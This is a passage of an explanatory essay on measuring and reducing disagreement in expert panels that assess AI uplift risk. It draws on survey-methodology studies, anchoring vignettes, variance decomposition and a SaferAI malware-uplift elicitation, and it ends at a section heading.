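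Conrad and Schober (2000), in *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey*, then tried the method on people answering questions about their own lives. Interviewers called 227 people twice, about a week apart, and asked the same ten questions each time. In the first call, they only read the questions aloud. In the second, interviewers could explain the terms to 109 people but not to the other 118.

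People changed 21.8% of their answers when the second interviewer could explain, and 11.0% when nobody explained anything. So about half the changes after an explanation would probably have happened without one, because people forget things or answer carelessly. A clarification round on an expert panel usually has no such comparison group, so its organizers can't tell how many revisions would have happened anyway.

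The changes that followed explanations were at least in the right direction. When people listed the purchases behind their answers, 95% of those purchases fitted the official definitions if the interviewer could explain the definitions, compared with 57% if not. In one call, a respondent who had earlier reported five people living at home changed the answer to four, though nobody had moved out, after learning that the survey excluded anyone away at school. The respondent's sister was at college.

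People rarely noticed that they needed help. In the recordings that Conrad and Schober transcribed, people asked for an explanation on only 6 of 165 questions, while interviewers explained 143, nearly always without being asked. In the laboratory, people asked more often, but still in only 39% of the awkward cases. A facilitator who asks a panel whether the question is clear will therefore probably hear that it is. The facilitator would learn more by asking each expert to describe the novice they have in mind.

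The misreadings were also hard to predict. The official definition of household furniture had 26 parts, and the researchers found signs of confusion about 23 of them. Rewriting a question beforehand removes the common misreadings but probably can't remove all the unusual ones.

The telephone study has limits as evidence about panels. The interviewers who could explain terms also warned people that official definitions might differ from their own and urged them to ask questions, so the warning may account for part of the effect. More importantly, the interviewers had an official definition to give. A facilitator may have no definition of "meaningful uplift", or several, and someone must settle on one before anyone can explain it.

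A facilitator could also influence the answers while explaining the words. West, Conrad and colleagues (2018), in *Can Conversational Interviewing Improve Survey Response Quality without Increasing Interviewer Effects?*, tested for this in a national face-to-face survey. Explanations improved the answers without making them depend much more on which interviewer a person had. But a panel usually has a single facilitator, so nobody could detect that person's influence by comparing facilitators.

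### More agreement, less certainty

The closest look at experts' answers before and after a discussion is *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts in understanding risks* (Singh, Sinner and colleagues, 2017), which is about threats to Tasman Bay and Golden Bay in New Zealand. The researchers first interviewed experts individually about risks to fisheries, shellfish farming, recreation or biodiversity. Each expert ranked up to five risks and scored the impact of each from 0 (none) to 1 (people can no longer enjoy the benefit at all), giving a lowest value, a highest value and a best estimate.

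The experts then attended a workshop, where facilitators showed them combined results from the interviews and asked them to defend their views. Afterwards the experts ranked and scored the risks again on their own. Fourteen gave answers both before and after the workshop.

Singh and colleagues had described four possible results in advance.

| | Best estimates move closer together | Best estimates move apart |
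|---|---|---|
| Experts' ranges narrow | Groupthink | Polarization into opposing camps |
| Experts' ranges widen | Better shared understanding, with less overconfidence | Shaken confidence |

On average, the experts' best estimates moved closer together and their ranges widened in all four subject areas. The typical distance between an expert's best estimate and the group average fell by 0.044 to 0.076, depending on the subject, while the ranges grew by 0.091 to 0.159. In 7 of 47 comparisons, the expert ended up further from the group average.

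Some of the new agreement came from adopting a common term for the same concern. Before the workshop, experts had named agriculture, forestry, land clearing or dredging as major risks, often because these activities put sediment into the water. During the workshop they agreed to call this risk sedimentation, and it rose from tenth place to first in the fisheries experts' ranking.

But the recreation experts also learned something from the fisheries and biodiversity experts. They had not seen land-based pollution as a leading concern before, and afterwards they put sedimentation among their top five risks. This also made the rankings more alike, and the published scores don't show how much of the agreement came from shared vocabulary and how much from new information.

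Because the experts had changed their terms, the researchers sometimes had to compare a score for agriculture before the workshop with a score for sedimentation after it. An expert could give different numbers for the two without having changed their mind about either. The study also had only two to six experts in each subject and no comparison group. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that having more time to think might explain the results.

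The wider ranges are evidence against groupthink, which normally makes people more confident. They don't rule it out, though, since an expert might move to the group's average out of politeness and widen their range to keep their old estimate inside it.

### Choosing a remedy

A panel might save time by finding out what kind of confusion it has before trying to fix it. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, tested this idea with paid online workers, who rated how similar two words were or how toxic an online comment was. Each worker marked the range of scores they would accept instead of giving one score. Chen and Zhang called an item ambiguous if the ranges were wide, because individual workers were unsure, and called it a case of disagreement if the ranges overlapped less than chance would predict.

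They then had new workers rate the items with one of two remedies. One was context, such as a sentence showing whether "bank" meant the side of a river or a place for money. The other was deliberation, in which separate groups of workers discussed items and wrote guidelines for the new raters.

| Measure, on the worst-affected tenth of items | Remedy | Change for word pairs | Change for comments |
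|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Context | −21.4% | −25.7% |
| Disagreement | Guidelines from deliberation | −22.2% | −11.2% |

A tenth of the items was only five per task, and extreme scores tend to fall when measured again, even without any intervention. But the wrong remedy seemed to work less well than the right one, and this tendency alone should have affected both about equally.

Applying one remedy to every item worked less well. Context still reduced ambiguity, but disagreement rose slightly, and the guidelines had no significant effect on either. Chen and Zhang also simulated giving each of the worst items the remedy that matched its problem. Average ambiguity and average disagreement both fell, but the drops were not statistically significant, perhaps because the simulation left at least 80% of the items unchanged.

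The study's "disagreement" differs from substantive disagreement about uplift. One guideline said that opposites such as "light" and "dark" are similar. Workers who had rated that pair differently learned what the task counted as similar, not a new fact about light or darkness, so their disagreement was definitional. Context also clarified the question when it showed which "bank" to rate. The results are therefore more informative about two ways of clarifying a task than about how to settle a difference in forecasts.

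Chen and Zhang's order of steps might carry over to uplift panels. They dealt with ambiguity before discussion, because earlier research suggested that discussion can fail when people lack context. They suggest repeating the process, since an item may be ready for discussion once its meaning is clear. They also say it is sometimes better to start with discussion, because people may need to argue before they discover what information is missing.

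Discussion doesn't resolve every disagreement. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) studied online workers who discussed how to classify items in one objective task and one subjective task. Whether they resolved a case depended on how much they had disagreed at first and why, and on how much they discussed it and how well. A University of Waterloo article about the research mentions fuzzy definitions, missing context and imprecise questions as sources of disagreement. So if experts still disagree after a short or badly run discussion, some of their disagreement may still be definitional.

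### Agreement for the wrong reasons

Suppose A expects 10% of novices to complete a procedure with a model and B expects 40%. After talking for an hour, both say 15%. B may have been imagining biology graduates and lowered the estimate on learning that the question excluded them. Or B may have understood the question from the start but learned about a trial during the conversation in which most novices failed. B may instead have deferred to A, who is better known, or both may have moved toward an average they saw on a graph. Only the first explanation involves a misunderstanding of the question, but all four could produce the same final numbers.

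Chalmers's warning that people can converge for the wrong reason applies most strongly to *groupthink*, in which members of a group avoid conflict and suppress their doubts. Singh and colleagues say it is more likely when members think alike and when the task is hard, because people who doubt their own ability are less willing to criticize. Uplift questions are hard in this way because few people know both virology and AI well. A virologist may accept whatever an AI researcher says about the model, and the AI researcher may do the same with the virologist's claims about the laboratory.

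That kind of deference can be sensible, since each expert knows more about their own field. But it is a mistake to then count their matching estimates as two independent opinions. If the virologist has adopted the AI researcher's number, the second estimate adds almost no evidence.

Most of IDEA's rules guard against groupthink. Experts commit to an estimate before they hear from the panel and give their final estimate alone, so nobody has to contradict a colleague in public. In the New Zealand workshop, facilitators also had to challenge people's opinions, and the organizers invited experts from all four subjects to every session. A good facilitator limits how long any one person speaks.

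Hemming and colleagues add that organizers should ask people with extreme estimates for their reasons and exclude an estimate only if it is clearly impossible. They recommend 10 to 20 experts who differ in age, background and specialty. They report that experience, publications and colleagues' recommendations are very poor predictors of who will estimate well, which is a good reason not to defer to the panel's most eminent member.

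These safeguards are weaker on a small panel. Only three people gave feedback on chemical weapons for Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1, and codenames would hardly hide identities in a group that small. Secrecy could also cause problems. If an expert says, "I can't tell you why, but the risk is much higher than that", the others can't examine the evidence and have to decide how far to trust the speaker. Showing the group average might pull people toward it, even without discussion.

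### Readings first, evidence second

A clarification round would be more informative if it dealt with the question's meaning and the evidence at separate times. It could work like this:

1. Each expert answers privately and writes down what they took the important words to mean, such as who counts as a novice and what help novices have without the model.
2. The facilitator shares these readings but not the estimates. The experts agree on one reading, or the organizers choose one. Nobody says what they expect to happen.
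3. Each expert privately estimates again, using the shared reading.
4. The experts see one another's estimates for the first time, exchange evidence and question each other's reasoning.
5. Each expert privately gives a final estimate.

In this invented example, four experts estimate what percentage of novices will complete a task with a model's help. Experts C and D at first take "novices" to mean biology graduates, but the panel then defines a novice as someone with no scientific training.

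| Expert | First estimate | After agreeing on the reading | After exchanging evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 5% | 8% |
| B | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| C | 30% | 8% | 10% |
| D | 45% | 25% | 15% |
| Gap between highest and lowest | 40 points | 20 points | 7 points |

After an ordinary discussion, the organizers would know only that the gap had fallen from 40 points to 7, and they might attribute the whole drop to clearer wording. With the extra estimate, they can see that 20 points of the drop came after the experts agreed on a reading and 13 after they exchanged evidence. They can also see that C differed from A and B almost entirely over the word "novice", whereas D still expected far more novices to succeed.

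Revisions in the final step could still reflect either learning or deference. To tell them apart, the organizers could first share written evidence without names or estimates, then collect another set of answers before showing anyone's numbers. They could also ask for a reason with every revision. "I hadn't seen that trial" suggests learning, while "I was a long way from everyone else" suggests conformity, though people may not admit to conforming or even recognize it.

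Some estimates would change between steps 1 and 3 even without a clarification, as they did in the telephone study. A comparison group would show how many, but half of a 15-person panel is too small to measure much. It may be easier to clarify some questions but not other, similar ones, then compare how much the same experts revise their estimates in each set.

Experts also can't easily discuss what a question means without giving away their estimates. An expert who says "we should exclude graduates, because they'd find this easy" has revealed part of a forecast. The facilitator could avoid this by talking to each expert separately, as the telephone interviewers did, and then sending everyone the same wording. That would also prevent experts from deferring to a colleague at this stage, although it takes more of the facilitator's time.

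Other ambiguities may come up only when experts start discussing evidence. If one cites a trial that allowed unlimited attempts, another may realize they had assumed a single attempt. The panel would then have to agree on the number of attempts and estimate again before going on, or it would count a definitional change as a response to evidence. If experts reject a shared reading because they object to its policy implications, they can give an estimate under each competing reading.

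None of these studies used both stages with a panel of experts. IDEA's opening meeting can clear up wording before the first estimates, which probably prevents some misunderstandings but leaves no record of how experts would have answered without it. Its later discussion covers wording and evidence together, as the New Zealand workshop did. Conrad and Schober's telephone study is the closest to the first stage. People answered the same questions twice without seeing anyone else's answers, and a comparison group received no explanations. The study had no second stage because people were reporting facts about their own lives, such as how many bedrooms they had, and didn't need anyone else's evidence.

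## How can the two kinds of disagreement be measured separately?

*Variance* measures the spread of the experts' answers. It is the average squared distance between each answer and the panel's average, so it uses every answer. The gap between the highest and lowest answers is easy to calculate, but it ignores the rest. If the experts have also said how they read the question, the variance splits exactly into two parts.

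### Splitting the variance

Let Y be an expert's answer and R the reading that the expert used. Then

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y|R)] + Var(E[Y|R])

Var(Y|R) is the variance among experts who share a reading, and the E in front of it averages that variance over the readings, giving more weight to readings that more experts use. So the first part measures how much experts disagree with others who understood the question the same way. E[Y|R] is the average answer under one reading, so the second part measures how far apart these averages are.

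Suppose four experts estimate what percentage of novices will "succeed" at a laboratory procedure with a model's help. A and B read "succeed" loosely, as finishing any one step, and answer 80 and 70. C and D read it strictly, as finishing the whole procedure, and answer 20 and 15. The overall average is 46.25 and the variance is about 842.

The variance is 25 among the loose readers and 6.25 among the strict ones, which averages to about 16. The two groups' averages are 75 and 17.5, each 28.75 points from the overall average, and 28.75 squared is about 827. So about 98% of the total variance is between readings.

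An interviewer can check whether 98% of the disagreement is definitional by asking all four experts to use the same reading. If they all use the strict reading, and A and B answer 15 and 10 while C and D repeat their 20 and 15, the variance falls to 12.5. If they all use the loose reading and answer 80, 70, 85 and 75, it falls to 31.25. Over 96% of the original variance disappears in both cases, so almost all of this panel's disagreement was definitional.

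### When the split misleads

A different panel could give the same first answers because the experts who expect more danger also prefer looser definitions, perhaps to make sure that the developer takes precautions. In the second panel below, A and B are more worried than C and D even under the strict reading. In the third panel, the worried experts are the ones who read the question strictly.

| Invented panel | First answers (A and B loose, C and D strict) | Answers when all use the strict reading | Share of first variance between readings | Variance before and after |
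|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80, 70, 20, 15 | 15, 10, 20, 15 | 98% | 842, then 12.5 |
| 2 | 80, 70, 20, 15 | 60, 50, 20, 15 | 98% | 842, then 367 |
| 3 | 40, 50, 40, 50 | 10, 15, 40, 50 | 0% | 25, then 280 |

The split gives 98% for each of the first two panels because it uses only the first answers. But a shared reading removes only 56% of the variance in the second panel.

When the experts in the third panel share a reading, the variance of their answers is eleven times as large. C and D expect far more novices to finish the whole procedure than A and B do. But A and B were originally counting single steps, which are easier, so the two differences cancelled out. Splitting the variance of the original answers gives zero variance between readings, even though A's answer falls from 40 to 10 when the reading changes.

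A second formula shows what goes wrong. Call an expert's answer under the strict reading S, and the extra amount that comes from using a looser reading D, which is zero for experts who were already reading strictly. The first answer is S + D, so

Var(Y) = Var(S) + Var(D) + 2 Cov(S, D)

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when people with high forecasts also get a large boost from their reading of the question, and negative when they get a small one. For the second panel, the three terms are about 367 for substantive disagreement, 100 for differences in reading, and 375 for the covariance term. The covariance term arises only because the worried experts also read the question loosely. It would be zero if everyone shared either a reading or a forecast, so it doesn't clearly belong to either kind of disagreement.

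### Asking everyone under every reading

Researchers can avoid the problem by having every expert answer the question under every reading. Each expert first answers the original question and writes down what they took it to mean, then answers each precise version in random order. Since the same people answer every version, it no longer matters which experts preferred which reading. The two-stage clarification round is a smaller version of this design, with only one shared reading.

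The design also shows whether the experts agree on how much the reading matters. Suppose A and B both expect 80% of novices to finish at least one step, but A expects 15% to finish the whole procedure and B expects 60%. They agree under the loose reading but differ by 45 points under the strict one. They probably disagree about how hard the later steps are, which is a substantive disagreement that doesn't show up under the loose reading.

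The design assumes that experts can set aside their own reading and answer honestly under someone else's. Some may keep their second answer close to their first to look consistent, and others may answer carelessly under a definition they strongly object to. Some answers also change for no particular reason, as they did in the telephone surveys. An interviewer can estimate this noise by asking a few questions twice. Without this check, the variance that remains under a shared reading mixes substantive disagreement with carelessness and unnoticed differences in reading.

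### The answer depends on the reading and the scale

The share of disagreement that a shared reading removes depends on which reading the experts share. If the second panel's experts all use the loose reading and answer 80, 70, 35 and 30, the variance falls to 467. The loose reading removes 45% of the disagreement, compared with 56% for the strict one.

The choice of scale can matter much more. Many forecasters work in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of success. On this scale, tenfold differences between small probabilities are about equally large, so 0.2% and 2% are roughly as far apart as 2% and 20%.

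Suppose A and B answer 20% and 2%, each using their own reading of the question. They then adopt a third reading, stricter than either, and answer 2% and 0.2%. In percentage points, the variance falls from 81 to 0.81, so the new reading removes 99% of the disagreement. In log-odds, the variance falls from about 1.57 to 1.35, or 14%. A still thinks success is ten times as likely as B does. The drop in percentage points comes mostly from moving both answers close to zero, where they have little room to differ.

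The better scale depends on what the answer is for. Percentage points are more useful to an official who wants the expected number of successful attacks, because that number rises in proportion to the probability. Log-odds are more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether experts see the task as similarly hard, although answers of exactly 0% or 100% become infinite on that scale. The reading and the scale, like a developer's definition, are best chosen before anyone sees the answers.

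### Vignettes that reveal where people put the labels

Experts often answer in labels, such as "slight" or "large", and may be unable to say where one label ends and the next begins. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) presents a method that doesn't require anyone to define the labels. People rate their own situation, then use the same labels to rate several invented people described in short passages called *anchoring vignettes*. Everyone reads the same vignettes, so when people rate the same vignette differently, the difference shows how they use the labels.

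They tried this on 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico, asking how much say each person had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The answer options ranged from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". Chinese respondents reported having more say than Mexican respondents did, even though Mexican voters had recently removed the ruling party in a free election and nothing similar had happened in China.

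The five vignettes described people without clean drinking water who had different amounts of say in government. Alison had the most, because her preferred candidate has promised to fix the problem and is about to win. Moses had the least. He can't vote, believes that nobody in government cares, and "suffers in silence". About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below Moses's. When the researchers compared people's ratings of themselves with their ratings of the vignettes, Mexican respondents came out as having more say than Chinese respondents.

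Nobody can measure political say directly, so a sceptic might suspect that the researchers preferred the correction because it gave the result they expected. King and colleagues also tested the method on eyesight, with 9,484 people in China and 1,183 in Slovakia. A standard analysis of how people rated their own vision found almost no difference between the countries. Half of the respondents also took an eye-chart test, which showed that vision was considerably worse in China. The ratings showed this too after they were corrected with vignettes.

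Vignettes for uplift could look like this:

> Researchers give 200 adults with no scientific training eight weeks to complete a harmless laboratory procedure. Half may use only the internet, and 5 of these 100 people finish. The other half may also use an AI model. Of these 100 people, 6 finish if they have Model K, 15 if they have Model L, and 50 if they have Model M.

Each expert first rates the uplift that a real system, Model X, would give the same people on the same procedure. The expert then rates K, L and M in random order. Here are two invented sets of ratings.

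| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | Moderate | Moderate |
| Model K (6 finish) | Slight | None |
| Model L (15 finish) | Large | Slight |
| Model M (50 finish) | Very large | Large |

A puts Model X between K and L, and B puts it between L and M, so B expects it to help novices more, even though the two seem to agree. King and colleagues turn such comparisons into a number. With J vignettes there are 2J + 1 positions, from 1 for below the lowest vignette to 2J + 1 for above the highest. Even numbers mark ties with a vignette. The three vignettes here give seven positions, with A's rating at 3 and B's at 5. If the experts had given Model X different labels but the same position, their disagreement would have been mostly about the labels.

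The method depends on two assumptions. The first is *response consistency*, meaning that people apply the same standards to the vignettes as to the real case. This could easily fail for uplift. An expert who knows that a rating of "large" would oblige a developer to add safeguards might hesitate to give it to Model X, but readily give it to an imaginary Model L.

The second is *vignette equivalence*, meaning that everyone understands each description the same way. While testing health questions in sub-Saharan Africa, King and colleagues found that some people thought anyone who would run 20 kilometres must be peculiar or even mentally ill, and so less healthy than someone who could run only 5. For uplift, a changing baseline could cause a similar problem. An expert who thinks in ratios would rank a rise from 5 to 15 above a rise from 40 to 55, while one who counts extra successes would reverse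 that ranking. In the three vignettes above, the baseline is always 5, so both experts would rank the models in the same order.

Vignettes can't correct for every difference in how experts read a question, because they show only how experts use the labels. If A imagines Model X with its biology filters on and B imagines it with them off, their ratings of K, L and M won't reveal this, so the question about Model X still has to be precise.

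Asking experts for an expected success rate is usually better than asking them to apply labels. But King and colleagues warn that very concrete questions about broad ideas often give answers that are more reliable but don't measure the right thing. Vignettes are most useful when a policy contains a label such as "meaningful". They show whether the panel would apply that label to a rise from 5 to 15, though a membership function would show more about how blurred each expert's boundary is.

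### Estimating each expert's cut-points

With enough ratings, researchers can estimate where each expert's labels begin and end. The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) does this for ratings of political institutions around the world, using the method described in *The V–Dem Measurement Model* (Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues, 2026). Typically about five experts rate each country in each year. For example, they rate how free a country was from political killings on a scale from 0 (systematic killings) to 4 (none). The labels in between include "somewhat respected" and "mostly respected", which some experts may apply more strictly than others.

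The model assumes that each case has a true level, z. Expert r perceives that level with a random error whose typical size is σᵣ, so a small σᵣ means a reliable expert. The expert then compares this perception with personal *cut-points*, the levels at which one label gives way to the next. If τᵣ,ₖ is the upper cut-point for label k, the probability that the expert chooses label k is

Pr(y = k) = F((τᵣ,ₖ − z)/σᵣ) − F((τᵣ,ₖ₋₁ − z)/σᵣ)

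F(x) is the probability that a random error, measured in units of its typical size, is below x. The formula therefore gives the probability that the expert's perception falls between the two cut-points for that label.

In an invented example, the only labels are "not meaningful" and "meaningful", and the model's true uplift is 0.5 on the underlying scale. A's cut-point is 0 and B's is 1. Both experts make errors that follow a bell curve with a typical size of 0.5. A calls the uplift meaningful if A perceives it as above 0, which has a probability of 1 − F(−1), or about 84%. For B, the probability is 1 − F(1), or about 16%. The two experts are equally accurate and see the same evidence, but they will usually give opposite answers.

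This describes definitional disagreement well, but the model doesn't represent lasting substantive disagreement separately. It assumes that all experts perceive the same true level, with only random error. Suppose B has the same cut-point as A but is sceptical of AI and sees every AI model as one unit less helpful than A does. B's ratings would look exactly as if B had a higher cut-point. Ratings of real AI models alone can't separate the two explanations, and the formula would treat B's scepticism as a stricter use of words. This mistake could be serious for AI, because some experts expect more from every AI model than others do.

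Vignettes help because they state the facts. If B is strict about words, B will also give low ratings to Models K, L and M. If B is sceptical about what AI can do, B should rate the vignettes much as A does and give low ratings only to real models. But V-Dem's formula uses the same cut-points for vignettes and real cases, so researchers studying uplift would have to add another term for each expert's general optimism or scepticism.

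V-Dem has used vignettes since 2016, because most of its experts rate only one country and the project needs a way to compare them. Some experts also rate a second country over a long period or several other countries for a single year. Even so, Pemstein and colleagues acknowledge that the model can't detect or correct differences in cut-points where too few ratings overlap. In those cases, it relies mainly on its starting assumptions that cut-points don't differ enormously and that experts from the same country have similar ones. When experts rank a question's vignettes inconsistently, the project writes new ones, and in 2018 it replaced about a fifth of the worst performers.

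### Jurors who agree until they have to name a sum

People may share a judgment and still disagree when they have to put a number on it. *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein, 1998) found this for punitive damages, which a court makes a defendant pay as punishment, on top of compensating the victim. People largely agreed on how outrageous a defendant's behaviour was and how severely to punish it, but their dollar awards were erratic.

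*Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997) describes the same experiment in more detail. The researchers recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas. Each person read ten cases in which a product had injured a customer, and the researchers varied the details to make 28 versions in all. One group rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was, and a second rated how much to punish the company, both from 0 to 6. A third group named a sum in dollars.

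The researchers then simulated juries by drawing 12 people's answers at random for each case and taking the median. They did this repeatedly and measured the correlation between one set of juries' medians and another's across the 28 cases, with 1 being a perfect correlation.

| What the simulated juries decided | Correlation with 12 people per jury | Correlation with 30 people per jury |
|---|---|---|
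| Outrage, 0 to 6 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Punishment, 0 to 6 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Punitive damages, in dollars | 0.42 | 0.80 |

In one case, the median award from simulated juries was $2 million, but 95% of the juries' awards fell between $500,000 and $15 million. Ratings of punishment predicted the whole sample's typical dollar awards better than another jury's dollar awards did (correlations of 0.77 and 0.69).

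Sunstein and colleagues attribute the jurors' disagreement over dollar awards to the scale. A scale from 0 to 6 has labeled endpoints, while a dollar scale starts at zero and has no upper limit. The jurors also had no shared reference amount for judging how severe a punishment $1 million is. Questions about how many people an AI-assisted attack would kill have the same problem. Two experts could agree that one model is much more dangerous than another and still give death tolls that differ by a factor of 100.

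However, some of the disagreement over dollars may have been substantive rather than about how to use a scale, since jurors could have had different beliefs about how much money it takes to hurt a large company. The 0 to 6 ratings could also hide differences, since two people who both answer 5 might have quite different punishments in mind. The high correlations are between medians, and individuals still varied considerably. The study covered only product injuries, and the simulated jurors never deliberated. The oil company Exxon, which had an obvious interest in limits on such awards, paid for the research, although Sunstein and colleagues say it bears no responsibility for their conclusions.

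The result also depends on whether researchers measure awards in dollars or in the logarithm of dollars. Sunstein and colleagues agree with other researchers that the logarithms of real jury awards are fairly predictable, but they argue that defendants pay in dollars, so this predictability is of little help to a company facing a $15 million award. A developer could make a similar mistake by reporting only that its experts agreed closely in log-odds.

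One possible remedy is to give all the experts the same reference point, such as the number of deaths in a known epidemic. But they may anchor on it. In another experiment that Sunstein and colleagues describe, jurors awarded more when the plaintiff asked for more. If a reference point brings the experts' estimates closer together, the experts may now be using the scale in the same way, or they may all have anchored on the same figure. Giving half of the panel a different reference point would help distinguish between these explanations.

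### What small panels can support

Most of this research used far more people than a panel on AI uplift has. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, report that the punitive damages study had an average of 107 answers for each combination of case and question. With that many people, even the median dollar awards were quite reliable. Only some of the people in a study have to rate anchoring vignettes. Salomon, Tandon and Murray (2004), in *Comparability of self rated health*, collected health ratings from 3,012 people in six countries but asked only 406 of them to rate vignettes. This saves money, but researchers have to assume that people with similar characteristics use the labels similarly, which is hard to check with ten experts.

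| Method | What it assumes | Data in the studies described | Can ten experts assessing one model use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance split from one round | Readings are unrelated to forecasts | None (the example is invented) | Yes, but the result may mislead |
| Every expert under every reading | Experts can answer under a reading they dislike | None (the example is invented) | Yes, with two or three readings |
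| Vignettes, comparing each person's ratings directly | Consistent standards and a shared understanding of the vignettes | 981 people, five vignettes | Yes, if every expert rates every vignette |
| Vignettes with a statistical model | The same, and that the model describes how standards vary | Thousands of ratings | No |
| Cut-point model | One true level per case, random errors and overlapping ratings | Thousands of experts, many cases each | No |

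Researchers can't fit the cut-point model to an uplift panel, mainly because each expert rates too few cases. With five labels, they would have to estimate four cut-points and a level of reliability for each expert, but an expert who rates one model supplies only one answer. V-Dem can manage with five experts per country because many of them rate a century or more of the country's history, and because it can compare them with thousands of other experts. An uplift panel could get more data by having each expert rate 20 or 30 models and vignettes, but this would take a lot of the experts' time.

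Vignettes that experts rate individually are more practical. According to King and colleagues, the first two or three provide much of the benefit if their levels are close to the real case. Three vignettes add only a few minutes to an interview.

Researchers can also calculate variances for a small panel, but these are poor estimates of the variances among specialists in general. If answers follow a bell curve and the panel is a random sample, a variance estimated from ten experts has a 95% confidence interval from about half the estimate to more than three times it. With the 46 specialists in the 2025 biorisk study, the interval would be about 0.7 to 1.6 times the estimate. With three people, it would be about a quarter of the estimate to 40 times it. Real panels aren't random samples, since organizers usually choose people they know or people who have published on the subject.

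This matters less if a developer only wants to know why its own advisers disagree. It then has everyone's answers and doesn't need to generalize, so the main remaining problems are carelessness and unnoticed differences in reading. For the three people who gave feedback on chemical weapons for Mythos 5.1, a variance would add almost nothing. Publishing each person's answer under two or three readings would be more useful.

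## How much disagreement about AI risk has sharpening the question removed?

Few studies of AI risk publish each expert's answers from before and after a discussion. In a pilot by the research organization SaferAI, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts how much language models would help criminals create malware. The appendix to their paper, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, lists both sets of individual estimates, so readers can work out how far the disagreement shrank.

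### A question about malware

In the scenario, a criminal group gets into a large US company's systems with targeted emails, then tries to create and install malware. Without a language model, the group has a 25% chance of succeeding at the malware step, a baseline that professional forecasters had estimated for another study. For each of five tasks from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, the experts estimated the group's chance of success with a model that could solve that task but nothing harder. The fastest human team had needed 7 minutes for the easiest task and 5.5 hours for the hardest.

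The organizers followed the IDEA protocol in a two-hour online workshop. For each task, experts spent seven and a half minutes reading and estimating alone. They then saw the estimates of the others in their group, discussed them for five minutes, and took two and a half minutes to revise. The two groups never discussed the tasks with each other.

Besides fixing the baseline, the organizers told experts to assume that the criminals had full access to the model and could use it however they liked. They didn't specify how well the company defended itself, how skilled the average criminal group was with language models, or how long the group had, and experts asked about all three. The question also didn't specify whether the model could solve the task every time or only once, or how many attempts it needed. Murray and colleagues noticed that experts were answering with slightly different assumptions.

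Two of the nine experts at the workshop misread the written question more seriously, despite an introduction, a warm-up discussion and the chance to compare answers with colleagues. The researchers confirmed this only by talking to participants afterwards, and then excluded both experts' answers.

Those two misreadings are probably the clearest definitional disagreement in the study, but nobody can calculate their effect from the published data. Of the nine experts, two left after an hour and seven answered everything. The appendix also lists seven experts, but two of them stop after the second task, so it seems to include the two who left early and omit the two who misread the question. The paper doesn't explain what those two misunderstood.

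For the experts who remain, the estimates in the appendix give the following standard deviations and shares of variance.

| Time the fastest human team needed for the task | Experts | Standard deviation before and after discussion (points) | Share of variance between the two groups, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 7 | 17.9, then 1.7 | 12%, then 16% |
| 42 minutes | 7 | 10.4, then 8.1 | 65%, then 83% |
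| 123 minutes | 5 | 8.9, then 6.8 | 38%, then 53% |
| 244 minutes | 5 | 12.4, then 14.0 | 64%, then 98% |
| 330 minutes | 5 | 18.2, then 18.6 | 96%, then 99% |

On the easiest task, about nine tenths of the spread disappeared, mostly because expert 6 moved from 75% to 30%. Without expert 6, the standard deviation falls from 3.7 to 1.5.

The appendix doesn't give expert 6's reasons. The expert may have first written down the chance that the criminals would fail, which is 75% without a model. On the next, harder task, expert 6's first answer was 25.1%, barely above the baseline. Someone who thought a weak model raised the chance of success to 75% probably wouldn't expect a stronger one to leave it at 25.1%, so the original answer looks like a mistake. But by then expert 6 had heard colleagues discuss the easiest task, and they might have changed the expert's mind.

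The shared baseline probably also contributed to agreement on the easiest task. All the experts were given a baseline of 25%, and their final answers ranged from 25.5% to 30%. One expert reasoned that a group with a 25% chance of success probably already had the skills the task tested. Experts who think a weak model adds almost nothing will answer close to the baseline, even if they imagine quite different criminals.

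### Two groups, two answers

Disagreement fell less on the 42-minute task, where the standard deviation dropped by only about a fifth. Between-group differences accounted for 83% of the remaining variance. Group A's final estimates averaged 41.5% and Group B's 27.7%.

On the two hardest tasks, the spread increased slightly. Experts mostly converged on their own group's view. For the 244-minute task, Group A's three remaining members ended at 55%, 60% and 60%, and Group B's two both ended at 33%. The gap between the groups' averages grew from 18 points to 25.

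Group A argued that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that could solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought the puzzles were poor evidence because real malware development involves many connected problems. They also thought few people know how to use a language model effectively. Before the last estimate, a member of Group B wrote that, after the discussion, they should think less about whether a puzzle was hard and more about whether it resembled a real network.

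Most of this disagreement looks substantive, since the groups expected different things to follow from the same test result. But some of it could be definitional. Group A seems to have pictured criminals who lacked technical skill but could get good help from a model, while Group B pictured criminals who struggled to use one. The organizers didn't specify how skilled the criminals were with language models, although experts had asked. Some of the 34-point gap on the hardest task might have disappeared if the organizers had specified this. Splitting the variance can't show how much of the gap that would be, because here it compares discussion groups and not readings of the question.

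The discussions may not have created the divide either. Even in the first estimates for the easiest task, everyone in Group A gave a higher answer than everyone in Group B except expert 6. The organizers had assigned people to groups by employer, and with so few experts, one group could easily have ended up more worried by chance. A joint discussion at the end would have shown whether either group could persuade the other.

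All five remaining experts expected a model that could solve the hardest task to give a gain of at least 13 points over the baseline. They would all call that uplift meaningful if the threshold were a gain of 10 points, but only Group A would if the threshold were a doubling of the chance of success. Murray and colleagues call the gain from early 2025 models "slight" and the gain from a model that solves all of Cybench "meaningful", but they don't give a threshold between the two.

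### A more detailed attacker

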